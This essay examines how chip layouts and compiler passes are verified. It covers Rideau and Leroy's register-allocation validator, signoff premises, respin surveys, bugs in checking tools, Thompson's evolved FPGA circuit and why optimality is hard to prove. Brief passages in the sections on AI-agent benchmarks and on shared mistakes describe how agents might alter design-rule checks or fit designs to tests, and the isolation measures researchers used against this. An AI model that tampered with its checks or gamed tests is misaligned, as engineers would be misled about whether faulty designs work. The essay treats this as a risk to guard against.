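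In *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, Rideau and Leroy (2010) wrote a validator to check the register allocator's output instead of proving the allocator correct. Compilation continues only if the validator accepts the new code.

A made-up three-step program shows how the validator works. The values x and y arrive in registers R1 and R2, and the result must end up in R1.

| Step | Original program | Allocation A | Allocation B |
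|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z = x + y | R2 = R1 + R2 | R1 = R1 + R2 |
| 2 | w = z × x | R1 = R2 × R1 | R1 = R1 × R1 |
| 3 | return w | return R1 | return R1 |

The validator first checks that the instructions correspond: an addition in the original has to be an addition in the new code, and so on. It then works backwards, listing which variable has to equal which register. For allocation A:

- Before step 3, w has to equal R1.
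- Before step 2, z has to equal R2 and x has to equal R1. Step 2 multiplies these pairs, so w and R1 will then be equal.
- Before step 1, x has to equal R1 and y has to equal R2. Step 1 adds these pairs, so z and R2 will then be equal. It doesn't touch R1, so x and R1 stay equal.

The values do arrive in those registers, so the validator accepts allocation A. For allocation B, both z and x have to equal R1 before step 2. But step 1 has overwritten R1 with the sum, while x still has its old value. The validator can't guarantee that x equals R1, so it rejects the code without trying any numbers. With x = 2 and y = 3, the original program and allocation A both return 10, while allocation B returns 25.

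The allocator does help the validator a little by supplying a list that pairs each new instruction with the original one. The validator checks this list too, so a wrong list can't make it accept faulty code.

Rideau and Leroy proved the validator sound, meaning that if it accepts the new code, that code behaves identically to the original. They wrote the proof in Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. The validator is 350 lines long, and its proof took 900 lines. Proving the original CompCert allocator and its spilling correct had taken more than 10,000 lines, even though the spilling method was very simple. With the validator, developers can try new allocators without writing new proofs.

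In tests, the validator rejected no correct code, and it found several mistakes in one of the two spilling methods that Rideau and Leroy had written. It added 6% to total compilation time. Unlike a proof about the allocator, it can't guarantee that compilation will always finish, because it might reject correct code.

*Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Monniaux, 2023) describes the same arrangement for scheduling, which reorders instructions so that they run faster. The comparison of the code before and after scheduling must be proved correct, but the scheduler need not be.

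Premise 2 has weaker support in chip design. Signoff programs generally don't come with a machine-checked proof of soundness, so engineers rely on experience and sometimes on a second program. But the reason for ignoring how a design was made is the same in both cases. Rideau and Leroy's proof makes no assumption about how the allocator chose the registers.

### Checks on designs by AI agents

Recent tests of AI agents show how these checks work when the designer is often wrong. Wong's benchmark, IC-Atlas, has 24 digital and 9 analog tasks, each starting from a specification and ending with a physical layout. Besides the functional and physical checks, independent programs analysed the timing and power of the digital layouts and simulated the analog ones with the resistance and capacitance of their wires included.

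Across 396 runs, 35.2% of the final analog submissions qualified, compared with 25.0% of the digital ones. If each of the six agents attempted each task twice, which is consistent with these numbers, 72 of 288 digital designs and 38 of 108 analog designs would have qualified. The checks therefore rejected more than 70% of the designs by examining the designs themselves, not the agents' reasons for them.

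This is good evidence that such checks can stop bad machine-made designs. It doesn't show how often the checks would reject human designs, because all the designers were AI agents. A high rejection rate also doesn't prove that the accepted designs are free of faults. Testing the checks on designs with known faults can reveal gaps. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) did this for *PhysDesignBench*, a set of 26 tasks about photonic devices, which guide and process light. Before using their evaluation programs, they tested them on valid and deliberately invalid designs.

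Momeni and colleagues also kept the checks independent of the designer. An agent that writes and runs code might alter a design-rule check, which a network that outputs only positions can't do. The researchers therefore ran the evaluation program in a separate container, an isolated software environment, where the agents could neither read nor change it. The program received only the submitted design, which it rebuilt and measured again.

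GPT-6 Astra, the agent with the highest overall score, produced valid designs for all 16 open-ended tasks, but only two reached at least 95% of every performance target. Passing the validity checks therefore did not show that a device performed well. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) similarly warns that a circuit can meet every electrical specification listed in its tests and still be impractical to manufacture, for example because nothing limits its area.

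*AMS-IO-Bench and AMS-IO-Agent* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI agent that designs the ring of input and output connections around the edge of a chip. More than 70% of its designs passed both the design-rule and the layout-versus-schematic checks. The researchers had one of the agent's rings manufactured in a 28-nanometre process and confirmed that it worked. One success is only weak support for premise 4, but it shows that a passing design from an AI agent can work in silicon.

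### Repairs, changes and reuse

This argument is only about whether to accept a layout. Engineers also repair layouts, change them for the next version of the chip, and reuse parts of them elsewhere, and knowing why things are where they are helps with those jobs.

Engineers notice the lack of reasons soonest when they repair a layout. A check shows where a fault is, but often not the best way to fix it. In the earlier timing example, a placer moved a macro and made a signal 0.08 nanoseconds late. The timing report would identify the slow path and its long wire, but not what the placer gained by moving the macro. If an engineer moved it back, that path might pass while another failed. If a note explained that the new position kept a routing channel clear, the engineer would have reason to try a stronger cell first. Wong reports that the agents also struggled with this kind of work, including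 repairing faults that had already been diagnosed, holding on to working designs, and allowing for the effects of one design stage on another.

A checker that explains the faults it finds can help with repairs, even if the designer can't explain the design. Rideau and Leroy acknowledge that their validator doesn't produce useful explanations when it finds an error. An earlier validator by Huang, Childers and Soffa does, but it hasn't been proved sound.

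Later changes to the chip raise a different problem. Suppose the next version needs a larger memory. A person who made the layout may remember which positions were deliberate. With a machine-made layout, the simplest option may be to run the placer again, but the new layout may be very different. Engineers' manual repairs to the old layout may no longer apply, and the new one has to go through signoff from the beginning.

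A layout reused at another factory also needs new checks, because a pass applies only to one set of rules, one cell library and one set of operating conditions. The original designer's reasons might help an engineer guess which parts will cause trouble, but they can't replace the checks. For example, a designer may have put a memory next to its port to keep the path short, but the signal may still arrive late in the new process.

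A company that expects to revise a chip many times might therefore prefer a slightly worse layout that its engineers understand. One that plans never to change the chip has less reason to.

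## Where a clean signoff falls short of a working chip

Chip companies run signoff before they send a design to the factory, yet most still have to correct the design and manufacture it again. The argument for relying on signoff had four premises: the reference and the rules state everything the chip needs, a layout that passes meets them, the result doesn't depend on the placer, and the checks' model matches the manufactured chip. Each is sometimes false. Some of the resulting faults come from the layout, but the most common kind is already in the design before anyone places a macro.

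### Faithful layouts of wrong designs

Siemens, which sells software for designing and checking chips, commissions a regular survey of chip projects from the Wilson Research Group. One question is how many times a project had to manufacture its chip before production could begin. A project counts as a first-silicon success if its first version is good enough for production. Each further version is called a respin and needs new masks. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports first-silicon success for 5% of projects, down from 14.4% in 2024.

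The 5% comes from a fairly small group. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) included 320 participants who worked on chips with fixed circuits. If all of them answered the question, about 16 reported a success. Many participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the most complex chips.

Earlier figures are higher but harder to compare, because the survey changed how it recruited participants in 2024. Siemens' *Part 12* (2023) gives 24% for 2022 and about 30% for the two decades before. Siemens' *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* advises against exact comparisons across the change. Siemens also has a commercial interest in news of failing chips. According to Siemens' *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024), the company wrote the 2024 questions and analysed the answers, but left its own customer list out of the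 sample.

Some respins are planned. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, a Synopsys executive says that some large chipmakers plan for as many as four. But even a planned respin means that the earlier version, which had presumably passed signoff, wasn't ready to sell.

Logic errors, where the circuit does the wrong thing, were the leading cause of respins in 2022. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* lists the next four causes as analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and yield, which is the share of manufactured chips that work. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reports that logic errors still led in 2024, but their share was stable or falling while yield, reliability, safety and security problems were rising. The shares add up to more than 100% because one respin can have several causes.

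These categories don't separate layout errors from the rest. Most logic errors can't come from the placer, because the mistake is already in the netlist it receives. A poor placement can increase power consumption by lengthening the wires and make the clock harder to distribute. But power and clocking faults can also start in the RTL, and yield problems can start in the factory. The surveys show that logic errors are the largest single category, but not how many respins a better layout would have prevented.

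Many logic faults begin with the specification. The Synopsys executive attributes 70% of respins to design errors that result from specification changes. In the 2022 survey, Siemens found that design errors were the largest source of logic faults, and that engineers often complained of changing, incorrect or incomplete specifications.

None of this is specific to machine placement. If the RTL contains an addition instead of a subtraction, every placement of the netlist will contain the addition too, and signoff will correctly report that the layout matches. The problem matters more for machine-made designs when an AI agent writes the RTL.

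### Why intentions are harder to check than netlists

The layout-versus-schematic check can cover every component and connection because it compares two complete lists of them. But nobody has a complete list of what a chip's designers intended. Engineers write down some of those intentions in a specification and turn some of the specification into tests, and a typical test tries only one sequence of inputs.

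*AIChipBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such tests can miss. Four AI coding agents made 9,136 attempts to write or improve RTL for circuits that run language models. The circuits were for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose logic and wiring the user configures after manufacture, so the benchmark covers RTL, not macro placement.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The circuit that runs the model stores some results from each step in a cache and uses them in later steps. Suppose a faulty cache stores each result without waiting for the next module to accept it. A delay in that module can then make the cache store a duplicate. The current token is still correct, so a test of the output passes. In a small circuit that the researchers built with this defect, the stored values were wrong from the second transfer of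 data, but the chosen token was correct until the sixth.

The agents debugged their designs with public tests. The researchers then froze each design and tested it on data and conditions that the agent had never seen. Of these designs, 148 passed every public test but failed this final acceptance test. The researchers also retested 69 accepted designs on new sequences, and 45 made at least one mistake within the 32 steps that the original tests had required.

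The mistakes were rare in any one design. Each of the 69 designs ran 32 sequences, and only 85 of the 2,208 runs went wrong. Of those 85, 9 involved new tokens alone. The others happened when the memory responded late, when the circuit had been reset in the middle of its work, or when the cache didn't start out empty. The researchers' own reference designs made no mistakes on the same sequences, so the tests could be passed.

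More tests would help, but they couldn't cover every input sequence. One of the smaller tasks has 4,096 possible tokens and requires eight steps, which allows 4,096⁸, or about 8 × 10²⁸, sequences before counting resets and delays. The task has 1,480 test cases. Some sets of tests still find far more faults than others. Of 48 designs with known defects, the public tests alone caught 3, while the full set caught 43.

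The agents had a clearer target than most chip projects do, because a reference program fixed the exact value of every output and stored number. A chip company, though, can test a design for months, and its engineers can read the code. People wrote some of the reference designs by hand, but the benchmark doesn't compare the agents with people working under the same limits, so it doesn't show whether human designers would have made fewer mistakes.

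With such a precise reference, a proof could in principle replace the tests. But as Donaldson (2026) points out in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, a program that checks proofs can't catch a mistake in the specification, which here is the reference program. In one of Wang and colleagues' designs, the RTL for the language model Gemma 2 2B matched its reference program in every test. However, the reference used simplified arithmetic and chose the same token as the full-precision model only 98.38% of the time, below the researchers' own threshold of 99%.

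Separate teams may check a product's circuit, software and power management, and each part may pass. Siemens' *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* explains that the product can still fail when these parts interact under real operating conditions.

### Properties missing from the list

A correct specification can still be incomplete. Signoff covers function, timing, power and the factory's rules, but a buyer may also care how hard the chip is to tamper with. The International Symposium on Physical Design held a contest on this problem in 2022. Knechtel, Gopinath and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Security Closure of Physical Layouts*, explain that design tools mainly optimize power, performance and area, which can undo security work from earlier stages.

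Contestants received finished layouts and had to make it harder for an attacker to add malicious circuitry during manufacture, or to read or disturb sensitive parts of the finished chip. The organizers measured the free space and wiring capacity an attacker could use, and how much of the sensitive circuitry was exposed. According to *SALSy* (2023), the score was design quality multiplied by security, so a contestant couldn't win by ignoring either.

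*Security Closure of IC Layouts Against Hardware Trojans* (2022) tests one protection method on the contest's designs. The protected layouts had 90.3% fewer open sites on average and no design-rule violations, but they used 18.5% more power. A placer that only minimizes wire length and congestion can leave these sites open, and a design-rule check doesn't measure how much room they give an attacker, so ordinary signoff would not detect that a layout is easy to tamper with.

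Once someone has defined a measure of security, software can apply it to any layout, as the contest's organizers did with scripts for a commercial layout tool. But someone has to think of the measure first, and a factory or customer may discover the need for it only after the chip is in use, when the chip is almost impossible to fix.

### Waivers, constraints and bugs

Even when the list is complete, a layout can pass the checks without meeting everything on it. One reason is that engineers may waive a violation, or accept it as harmless. Many waivers are correct, since design-rule checks report false errors, but a report can contain so many false errors that nobody looks at each one. For example, Siemens (2026) promotes an article about reports with thousands of false violations from a check on signals that pass between parts of a chip with different resets. The article's title is marketing,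 so it isn't evidence of how common such reports are. If an engineer waives a whole group of violations to get through such a report, a real fault may be among them.

A mistake in the timing constraints can also produce a clean report. In the earlier example, a placer moved a macro and left a path with a slack of −0.08 nanoseconds at a clock period of 1.30. Suppose the constraint file gives the period as 1.50 by mistake:

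1.50 − 0.05 − (0.08 + 0.90 + 0.35) = +0.12 ns

If the constraints set too long a clock period, a path that is too slow can pass the timing check, but the chip will still fail at its intended speed. This is a failure of premise 1, because the constraints are part of the reference. If the period is correct but someone has wrongly listed the path as false, premise 2 fails, because the program skips a deadline that still applies.

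A good placement can hide such a mistake for years, because the signal still arrives on time if the wire on the wrongly listed path happens to be short. But layout tools use the same constraint file as the timing check, so nothing makes them keep that wire short. They may lengthen it to make room for paths that are checked for timing. The next layout could then contain a real fault, although neither the circuit nor the constraint file has changed.

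The checking programs also have bugs. In *Who checks the checkers?*, Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues looked for them in three major commercial equivalence checkers that chip companies trust to help approve designs. These tools compare RTL with a program written in C or a related language, so they work at an earlier stage than the checkers that compare netlists.

Equifuzz, a research tool, generates short random programs that have no inputs and so always give the same result. It runs each program to find the result, then uses the checker to test whether the program is equivalent to a circuit that always outputs that number. If the checker reports a difference, one of the tools is probably wrong.

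In one case, the program's result was 1, but the checker calculated −1 and reported that the program and the circuit differed. This mistake would only waste an engineer's time. When the researchers replaced the circuit with one that outputs −1, the checker reported that the two were equivalent, which is the kind of mistake that could let a wrong design through in real use. The vendors confirmed 12 bugs, and in 7 of them the checker accepted designs that weren't equivalent.

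Donaldson reports that the vendors have since fixed the confirmed bugs, but isn't sure how dangerous bugs in checking tools are. The doubt is reasonable because the bugs came from unusual combinations of language features in random programs. For one of them to let a faulty chip through, a real design would have to contain such a combination and have an error in the same place.

Researchers have also found bugs in the tools that make designs. In *A Novel Mutation Based Method for Detecting FPGA Logic Synthesis Tool Bugs*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took existing designs and changed parts that couldn't affect the output. If the synthesized circuit then behaved differently, the synthesis tool had a bug. They reported 15 bugs in five months, and the developers confirmed 9 of them as new. In *SynFuzz*, Saravanan, Patnala and colleagues (2025) found 7 new synthesis bugs by running RTL and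 netlists on the same inputs.

Simulators, which engineers use to test RTL, have similar problems. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026) describes 16 bugs in three simulators, 15 of them previously unreported. Some of these bugs produce plausible but wrong results without a warning, so a faulty design could appear to pass its tests.

These numbers are evidence that such tools have bugs, but they don't measure how many faulty chips result. An error introduced by a synthesis bug, for example, can reach a chip only if the equivalence checker also fails to catch it in the netlist.

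### Mistakes that the designer and the checker share

Suppose a synthesis program makes a mistake in one design out of 1,000, and the equivalence checker misses one mistake out of 100. If the two failures are unrelated, one design in 100,000 gets through with a fault. But if both programs misinterpret the same feature of the design language, the checker may miss every mistake that synthesis makes with it, and up to one design in 1,000 could get through with a fault.

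Premise 3 still holds in such a case, because the checker gives the same result for the same design, whatever its origin. But the shared mistake makes premise 2 more likely to fail for designs from that tool, so a pass is weaker evidence for those designs than for others.

Tools from the same vendor may share code, and therefore mistakes. In the security contest, Knechtel and colleagues made the original layouts with Cadence's layout tool and based the evaluation on the same tool. They had no reason to expect an error, and contestants could use any tools. Still, if the tool applied a rule incorrectly, it could have drawn a wrong shape and then measured it as correct. Silicon Sprint reduces this risk by using two design-rule programs on the encryption block, provided they don't share code or a faulty rule file.

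Tools from different vendors can still share input files. Synthesis and equivalence checking both use the cell library to determine what each cell does, and Saravanan and colleagues showed that a corrupted library can lead to a wrong circuit that passes a leading equivalence checker. For the layout-versus-schematic check, Lienig and Scheible advise rebuilding each cell from its shapes, which removes one shared source of error.

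AI may create a new kind of shared mistake. Siemens' *AI in Functional Verification* reports that 82.8% of the 604 participants in the 2026 survey said they used AI or machine learning in verification beyond trials, though only 9.0% described it as broadly integrated. If the same model writes the RTL and its tests, it may misunderstand the specification the same way both times, and a second model with similar training might too. Human teams also have this problem, which is one reason to have different people write the design and the tests.

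Wang and colleagues took precautions against the related problem of an agent fitting its design to the checks. The agents could get correct values from the reference program but couldn't read its code. They never received the results of the hidden tests, and the evaluation rejected any submission that changed protected files.

AlphaChip is in a better position than these agents because it can't edit the constraint file or the checking programs. It works from the same netlist as those programs, but so would a human designer.

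### Physical effects outside the model

The last premise is that the manufactured chip behaves like the model in the checks. Design rules are one approximate part of that model. Factories print the layers with light, which blurs fine detail, so the quality of a printed shape depends on the shapes around it. A simple rule limits only one shape or pair of shapes at a time, so an arrangement of many shapes may satisfy every rule and still print badly on some of the chips.

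The surveys are only weak evidence about this, because although yield was among the top five causes of respins in 2022, dust or badly adjusted machines can lower it too. Factories can simulate how a layout will print and add rules for arrangements that cause trouble. A macro placer also has limited influence over this, because the shapes inside the macros and cells are fixed and a router draws the wires between them.

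A much larger gap between model and reality appeared in the experiment described in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997). The goal was a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz signal from a 10-kilohertz one. The circuit could use 100 cells in the corner of an FPGA, but no clock or other timing components. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while the slower signal takes a millisecond to repeat. Many people thought the task was impossible.

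Thompson used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on biological evolution. It started with 50 random configurations of the cells, each a string of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each configuration onto the real chip and measured how differently the output responded to the two signals. It then made the next 50 by copying the best configuration and by combining and randomly changing others, favouring the better ones. After 5,000 rounds, which took two to three weeks, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts whenever the signal changed.

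Along the way, the output had waveforms that would "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". Designers normally connect logic gates, which are small groups of transistors, so that their outputs settle at a voltage that represents 0 or 1. The algorithm had no such restriction and used whatever the transistors happened to do.

Thompson then fixed the outputs of individual cells at constant values to find out which ones mattered. Some had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when they were fixed. Thompson suggested that they affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling. A netlist contains neither effect, so an engineer who traced the connections would wrongly conclude that these cells were irrelevant.

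Every configuration the algorithm could try was electrically safe for this FPGA, so the search needed no rule checks. The resulting circuit met the chip's rules but didn't stay within digital logic. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes another evolved circuit, which picked up radio waves from a nearby computer and used them.

Ordinary chip design excludes this behaviour by restricting what a designer can build. The outputs of standard cells settle at 0 or 1 if the designer uses the cells as intended. The voltage on a wire can rise and fall in complicated ways between clock ticks without affecting the logic, as long as it settles before the setup time begins and stays steady through the hold time. The timing check can therefore ignore nearly everything about the waveform except when it settles.

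Designers also avoid loops of gates that don't pass through a register. Static timing analysis can't calculate arrival times in such a loop. Suppose gate A feeds gate B, B feeds A, and each step takes 0.1 nanoseconds. The latest signal at B would arrive 0.1 nanoseconds after the latest signal at A, but the latest signal at A would have to arrive at least 0.1 nanoseconds after the one at B. The latest signal at A would then have to arrive at least 0.2 nanoseconds after itself, which is impossible. Thompson's circuit had many such loops.

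Minimum gaps, parasitic extraction and the IR drop check deal with most of the remaining interactions. These include disturbances through the power supply, which may have been how Thompson's unconnected cells affected his circuit.

AlphaChip works within all these restrictions. It can move a memory, but it can't remove the clock, connect gates in a loop or invent a new kind of cell. Premise 4 is therefore much safer for its layouts than for Thompson's circuit. But the restrictions also exclude some very efficient designs. Thompson's circuit did its job with fewer than 100 logic cells by using physical effects that digital designers avoid.

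### Whether a strong optimizer finds more gaps

A human designer often follows habits that aren't in any specification, such as leaving extra room around a sensitive block. An optimizer has only its objective and can try far more arrangements, which is a reason to expect it to find gaps in the checks more often than a person would.

As an invented example, suppose many layouts all have a true slack of zero, and the timing program's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02 nanoseconds. If a designer tries 10 layouts and keeps the one with the best estimate, that estimate will be about 0.03 nanoseconds too high on average. If a layout program tries a million layouts and does the same, the estimate will be about 0.10 nanoseconds too high on average. A safety margin of 0.05 nanoseconds would usually be enough for the designer, but not for the layout program.

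The example assumes that the errors are independent and that the program optimizes the signoff estimate itself. AlphaChip's proxy cost doesn't include timing, so its search does little to favor layouts that look good only because of errors in the timing calculation. The commercial tools run later do optimize timing, but they do the same for a human designer's layout. An agent that could run signoff repeatedly and keep the best result would be closer to the example.

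Thompson's experiment is the clearest evidence that a search can find physical effects that designers leave out of their models. But the algorithm measured real hardware and had none of the usual restrictions, so the result doesn't transfer easily to a placer that works on a computer model. Such a placer can exploit errors in its model, but it can find effects missing from the model only by accident.

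AIChipBench, which is more recent, reports 1,536 attempts by agents to make a correct design faster without using much more area. Only 965 ended with a correct design, a failure rate of 37%. Some of the failed attempts may have run out of time, and an engineer under the same pressure might also have introduced faults. The tests caught these failures, but the 45 accepted designs that later produced errors show that similar faults can get past a test suite.

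The fall in first-silicon success is poor evidence on this question, even though it came as AI was spreading in chip design. Chips also became more complex and more dependent on software over the same period, and Siemens says its study doesn't establish a cause. Google's use of AlphaChip in three generations of TPU shows that machine-made layouts can go into working products, but it doesn't show how many respins those chips needed.

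To compare a learned placer fairly with human designers, researchers would have to give both the same netlists, manufacture both sets of layouts, and count the faults that signoff missed in each set. They would need many chips, because a placer that doubled a very small rate of missed faults could still produce a long run of working chips.

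## What optimality means and why it is hard to check

A layout that passes signoff and works in silicon may still be poor. Another arrangement of the same macros might have made the chip faster or cut its power consumption. Some claims about this kind of quality are much harder to check than others.

### Four claims about quality

| Claim | Example | What proves it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
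| Good enough for a target | "Closes timing at 1.30 ns" | A timing report with no negative slack | One late signal |
| Better than a baseline | "Has 5% less wire than the engineer's layout" | Measurements of both layouts | The same measurements |
| Within a stated factor of optimal | "Has at most 1.2 times the least possible wire" | The layout, plus a limit that no layout can beat | A layout with much less wire |
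| Optimal | "No layout has less wire" | The layout, plus a limit equal to its own wire length | A layout with slightly less wire |

The claim that a layout closes timing at 1.30 nanoseconds is a correctness claim. Static timing analysis can settle it from that layout alone, to the accuracy of its model. The same applies to any measurable target, such as a limit on power, however demanding it is. But one layout missing a target doesn't prove that no layout can meet it. For example, Kahng notes that engineers know a placement is routable only once a router has routed it. If one router fails, another might still succeed.

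A comparison with a baseline also needs only measurements, if the same tools measure both layouts. Once the wire length of the engineer's layout is known, "5% less" can be checked like any other target. But beating a weak baseline is weak evidence of a good layout, and much of the dispute over AlphaChip is about baselines.

The other two claims are about layouts that nobody has seen, and they need a precise scope. "The fastest possible chip" covers every netlist that could do the same job, because synthesis might have chosen different gates. Researchers can hope to prove a narrower claim, such as "no legal placement of this netlist has a smaller half-perimeter wirelength".

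### Trade-offs between objectives

Chip designers usually care about power, performance and area together, and then there may be no single best layout. Here are four invented layouts of one block:

| Layout | Shortest clock period (ns) | Power (mW) | Area (mm²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.20 | 520 | 4.0 |
| B | 1.30 | 450 | 4.0 |
| C | 1.30 | 470 | 3.7 |
| D | 1.35 | 480 | 4.1 |

D is worse than both B and C on every measure, so there is no reason to choose it. A is the fastest, B uses the least power and C is the smallest. None of these three beats another on one measure without losing on a different one. Economists and engineers call such a set a Pareto front.

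A formula can pick the better layout, but which one wins depends on the weights. If the score is power plus 100 times area, and lower is better, B scores 850 and C scores 840, so C wins. If area is multiplied by 50 instead, B scores 650 and C scores 655, so B wins. AlphaChip's proxy cost is a formula of this kind, so even a layout with the lowest possible proxy cost would be optimal only for the weights used in that formula.

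These conflicts also occur in practice. Adya, Yildiz and colleagues (2003) explain in *Benchmarking For Large-scale Placement and Beyond* that techniques for improving timing often increase both wire length and congestion. They also compared two settings of a placer called Dragon on a test netlist with 15% empty space. Packing the cells to one side made the wires about 6% shorter than spreading the space out to relieve congestion, but it made the layout much harder to route.

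### Why a layout can't prove that it is the best

Even with a single objective, proving that a layout is the best is much harder than proving that it is good. Someone who claims that a netlist fits in a layout with a total wire length of 14 can prove it by handing over the layout. A short program can then add up the half-perimeters of the nets and check for overlaps.

Now suppose they claim that no layout has a length below 14. The same layout doesn't prove this, because the claim is about all the other layouts too. A layout of length 13 would refute it, but failing to find one proves little. With nine modules in nine positions, a computer can try all 362,880 arrangements. With 30 modules in 30 positions, there are about 2.7 × 10³². The mathematician Kurt Anstreicher estimates in Science News' *Computer grid cracks problem* that checking a trillion of these per second would take over 100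 times the age of the universe.

Complexity theory describes this difference using certificates, which are short proofs that a computer can check quickly. A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate, and in the class coNP if every "no" has one. "Does some layout have a length of at most 13?" is in NP, because the layout itself is the certificate. "Do all layouts have a length of at least 14?" is in coNP, because one shorter layout proves that the answer is no.

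To prove that a layout of length 14 is optimal, someone has to prove that no shorter layout exists. This is a coNP question, and no known method always gives a short proof. Placement is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so if short proofs of optimality always existed, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe they are different.

Like a proof that a placement is optimal, equivalence checking must cover every case, and in the worst case it is just as hard. But the versions of a circuit before and after layout are usually so similar that the solver can compare them one small piece at a time. A placement is harder to divide up because moving one macro can change the best positions for many others.

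Asking only for a layout within some factor of the best doesn't help in general. Kahng and Reda (2006) state in *Zero-Change Netlist Transformations* that no fast algorithm can guarantee a constant factor for every placement problem unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. They cite a proof by Sahni and Gonzalez that connects placement with another hard problem, deciding whether a graph contains a loop that visits every point exactly once.

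The connection is easiest to see if the distances between positions can be anything. For example, the five points of a graph can serve as positions for five components, with a distance of 1 between two positions if the graph links them and 1,000 if it doesn't. Wires join the components in a ring. If the graph has a loop that passes through each point once, the components can be placed along it with a total wire length of 5. Otherwise at least one wire has to cover a distance of 1,000, and the total is at least 1,004. A fast program that always came within a factor of 100 of the shortest total would return at most 500 in the first case, so we could tell from its answer whether the loop exists.

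These results are about the worst case. They don't show that any particular chip is hard to place well, or that nobody can prove a particular layout optimal.

### Netlists with a planted answer

Researchers can measure how far a placer falls short of the optimum if they know it in advance. One method is to start with a layout and build a netlist for which that layout is optimal. *Optimality and Scalability Study of Existing Placement Algorithms* (Chang, Cong and Xie, 2003) did this with an algorithm called PEKO, short for "Placement Example with Known Optimal wirelength".

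Their small example has nine square modules of equal size in three rows of three. Number them 1 to 3 along the bottom, 4 to 6 in the middle and 7 to 9 along the top. PEKO adds two nets with four pins, two with three pins and six with two pins, and each net joins modules that are packed as tightly as possible. If the distance between neighbouring modules is 1, the shortest possible net with n pins has length

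⌈√n⌉ + ⌈n / ⌈√n⌉⌉ − 2

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For three pins, √3 rounds up to 2 and 3/2 also rounds up to 2, so the length is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2. For four pins it is also 2, and for two pins it is 1.

Chang and colleagues put the 4-pin nets in the lower left and lower right corners, like A and B below. The other nets in the table are made up, but any choice that follows the rule gives the same total.

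| Net | Modules | Length as built | Length after swapping 1 and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4, 7, 8 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 6, 8, 9 | 2 | 4 |
| E | 1, 2 | 1 | 3 |
| F | 1, 4 | 1 | 3 |
| G | 3, 6 | 1 | 1 |
| H | 5, 8 | 1 | 1 |
| I | 7, 8 | 1 | 1 |
| J | 8, 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | | 14 | 24 |

The total length as built is 6 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 14. No layout can shorten any of these nets, so 14 is the minimum. The placer receives only the list of nets, without the positions. If it returned the layout with modules 1 and 9 swapped, the total would be 24, about 1.71 times the minimum.

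The proof is short because every net reaches its minimum in the same layout. Anyone could work out the limit of 14 from the netlist alone and use it to confirm that a layout of length 14 is optimal. In an ordinary netlist, different nets need the same space, so even the best layout is usually longer than the sum of the minimums.

Chang and colleagues generated 18 netlists with between 12,506 and 210,341 modules, matching the number of modules and the mix of net sizes in a set of IBM circuits. They ran each of four placers once on every netlist. The average wire length was 1.46 times optimal for mPL, 1.84 for Cadence's QPlace, 2.09 for Dragon and 2.38 for Capo. On netlists ten times as large, the averages were 4% to 25% worse, although none of the placers finished all 18 of these larger netlists.

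These results come from 2003 placers run on unusual netlists. All the modules were the same size, and in the optimal layout every net joined close neighbours, while real circuits also need long connections. The test also left out timing and routing. Adya and colleagues point out that Capo spreads empty space evenly to make routing easier, which lengthens the wires and so worsens its result on this test.

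Adya and colleagues also tested placers on square grids, where each module connects only to the modules next to it. Most people shown the netlist as a grid would see the best layout at once. On a 10-by-10 grid, the shortest possible wire length was 184. One version of Capo found it, but Dragon's layout measured 293. A version of mPL achieved 168, which is below the optimum, but only because some of its cells overlapped. Comparing wire lengths is therefore meaningless until someone has checked that the layouts are legal. On a 200-by-200 grid, no placer found the optimum, and the results ranged from 1.03 to 2.49 times optimal.

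### More realistic benchmarks

Cong, Romesis and colleagues (2007) report in *Locality and Utilization in Placement Suboptimality* that newer placers had reduced the excess wire length on PEKO to about 12–40%. They also built two new sets of netlists that avoid some of PEKO's limitations.

The first set, PEKO-MC, includes long connections. Cong and colleagues took a finished layout, left every module in place, and changed some of the nets until the layout was optimal. Suppose two fixed pads are 10 units apart horizontally and 6 vertically. Any chain of nets connecting them must have a total length of at least 16. A chain of nets with lengths 5, 7 and 4 has that minimum length, so moving the modules between the pads can't shorten it. Cong and colleagues arranged all the long nets into chains like this. About 60–70% of the nets were the same as in the original circuit. The three placers they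 tested always came within 7% of the optimum. Cong and colleagues attribute this to the chains, which give many modules a range of equally good positions.

The other set, PEKO-MS, has macros of different sizes and empty space between the modules. Cong and colleagues couldn't make its planted layouts exactly optimal, but they proved that most were within 3% of the optimum and all within 8%. Nine placers averaged 1.20 to 3.51 times the wirelength of the planted layouts. mPL6, which was never more than 7% above the optimum on PEKO-MC, averaged 34% above the planted layouts on PEKO-MS. The measured gap therefore depends heavily on the kind of netlist, and neither figure can be assumed to hold for a real chip. Kahng confirms that the remaining gap for real circuits is unknown.

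Researchers can get a little closer to real circuits by modifying them. One method, scaling, combines separate copies of a netlist into a larger one. Suppose a placer lays out a netlist with a wire length of 100. Repeating that layout four times gives a length of 400 for a netlist made of four copies. If the placer produces 440 for the larger netlist, its result is at least 40 above the optimum. The gap may be larger, because the original layout may not have been optimal either.

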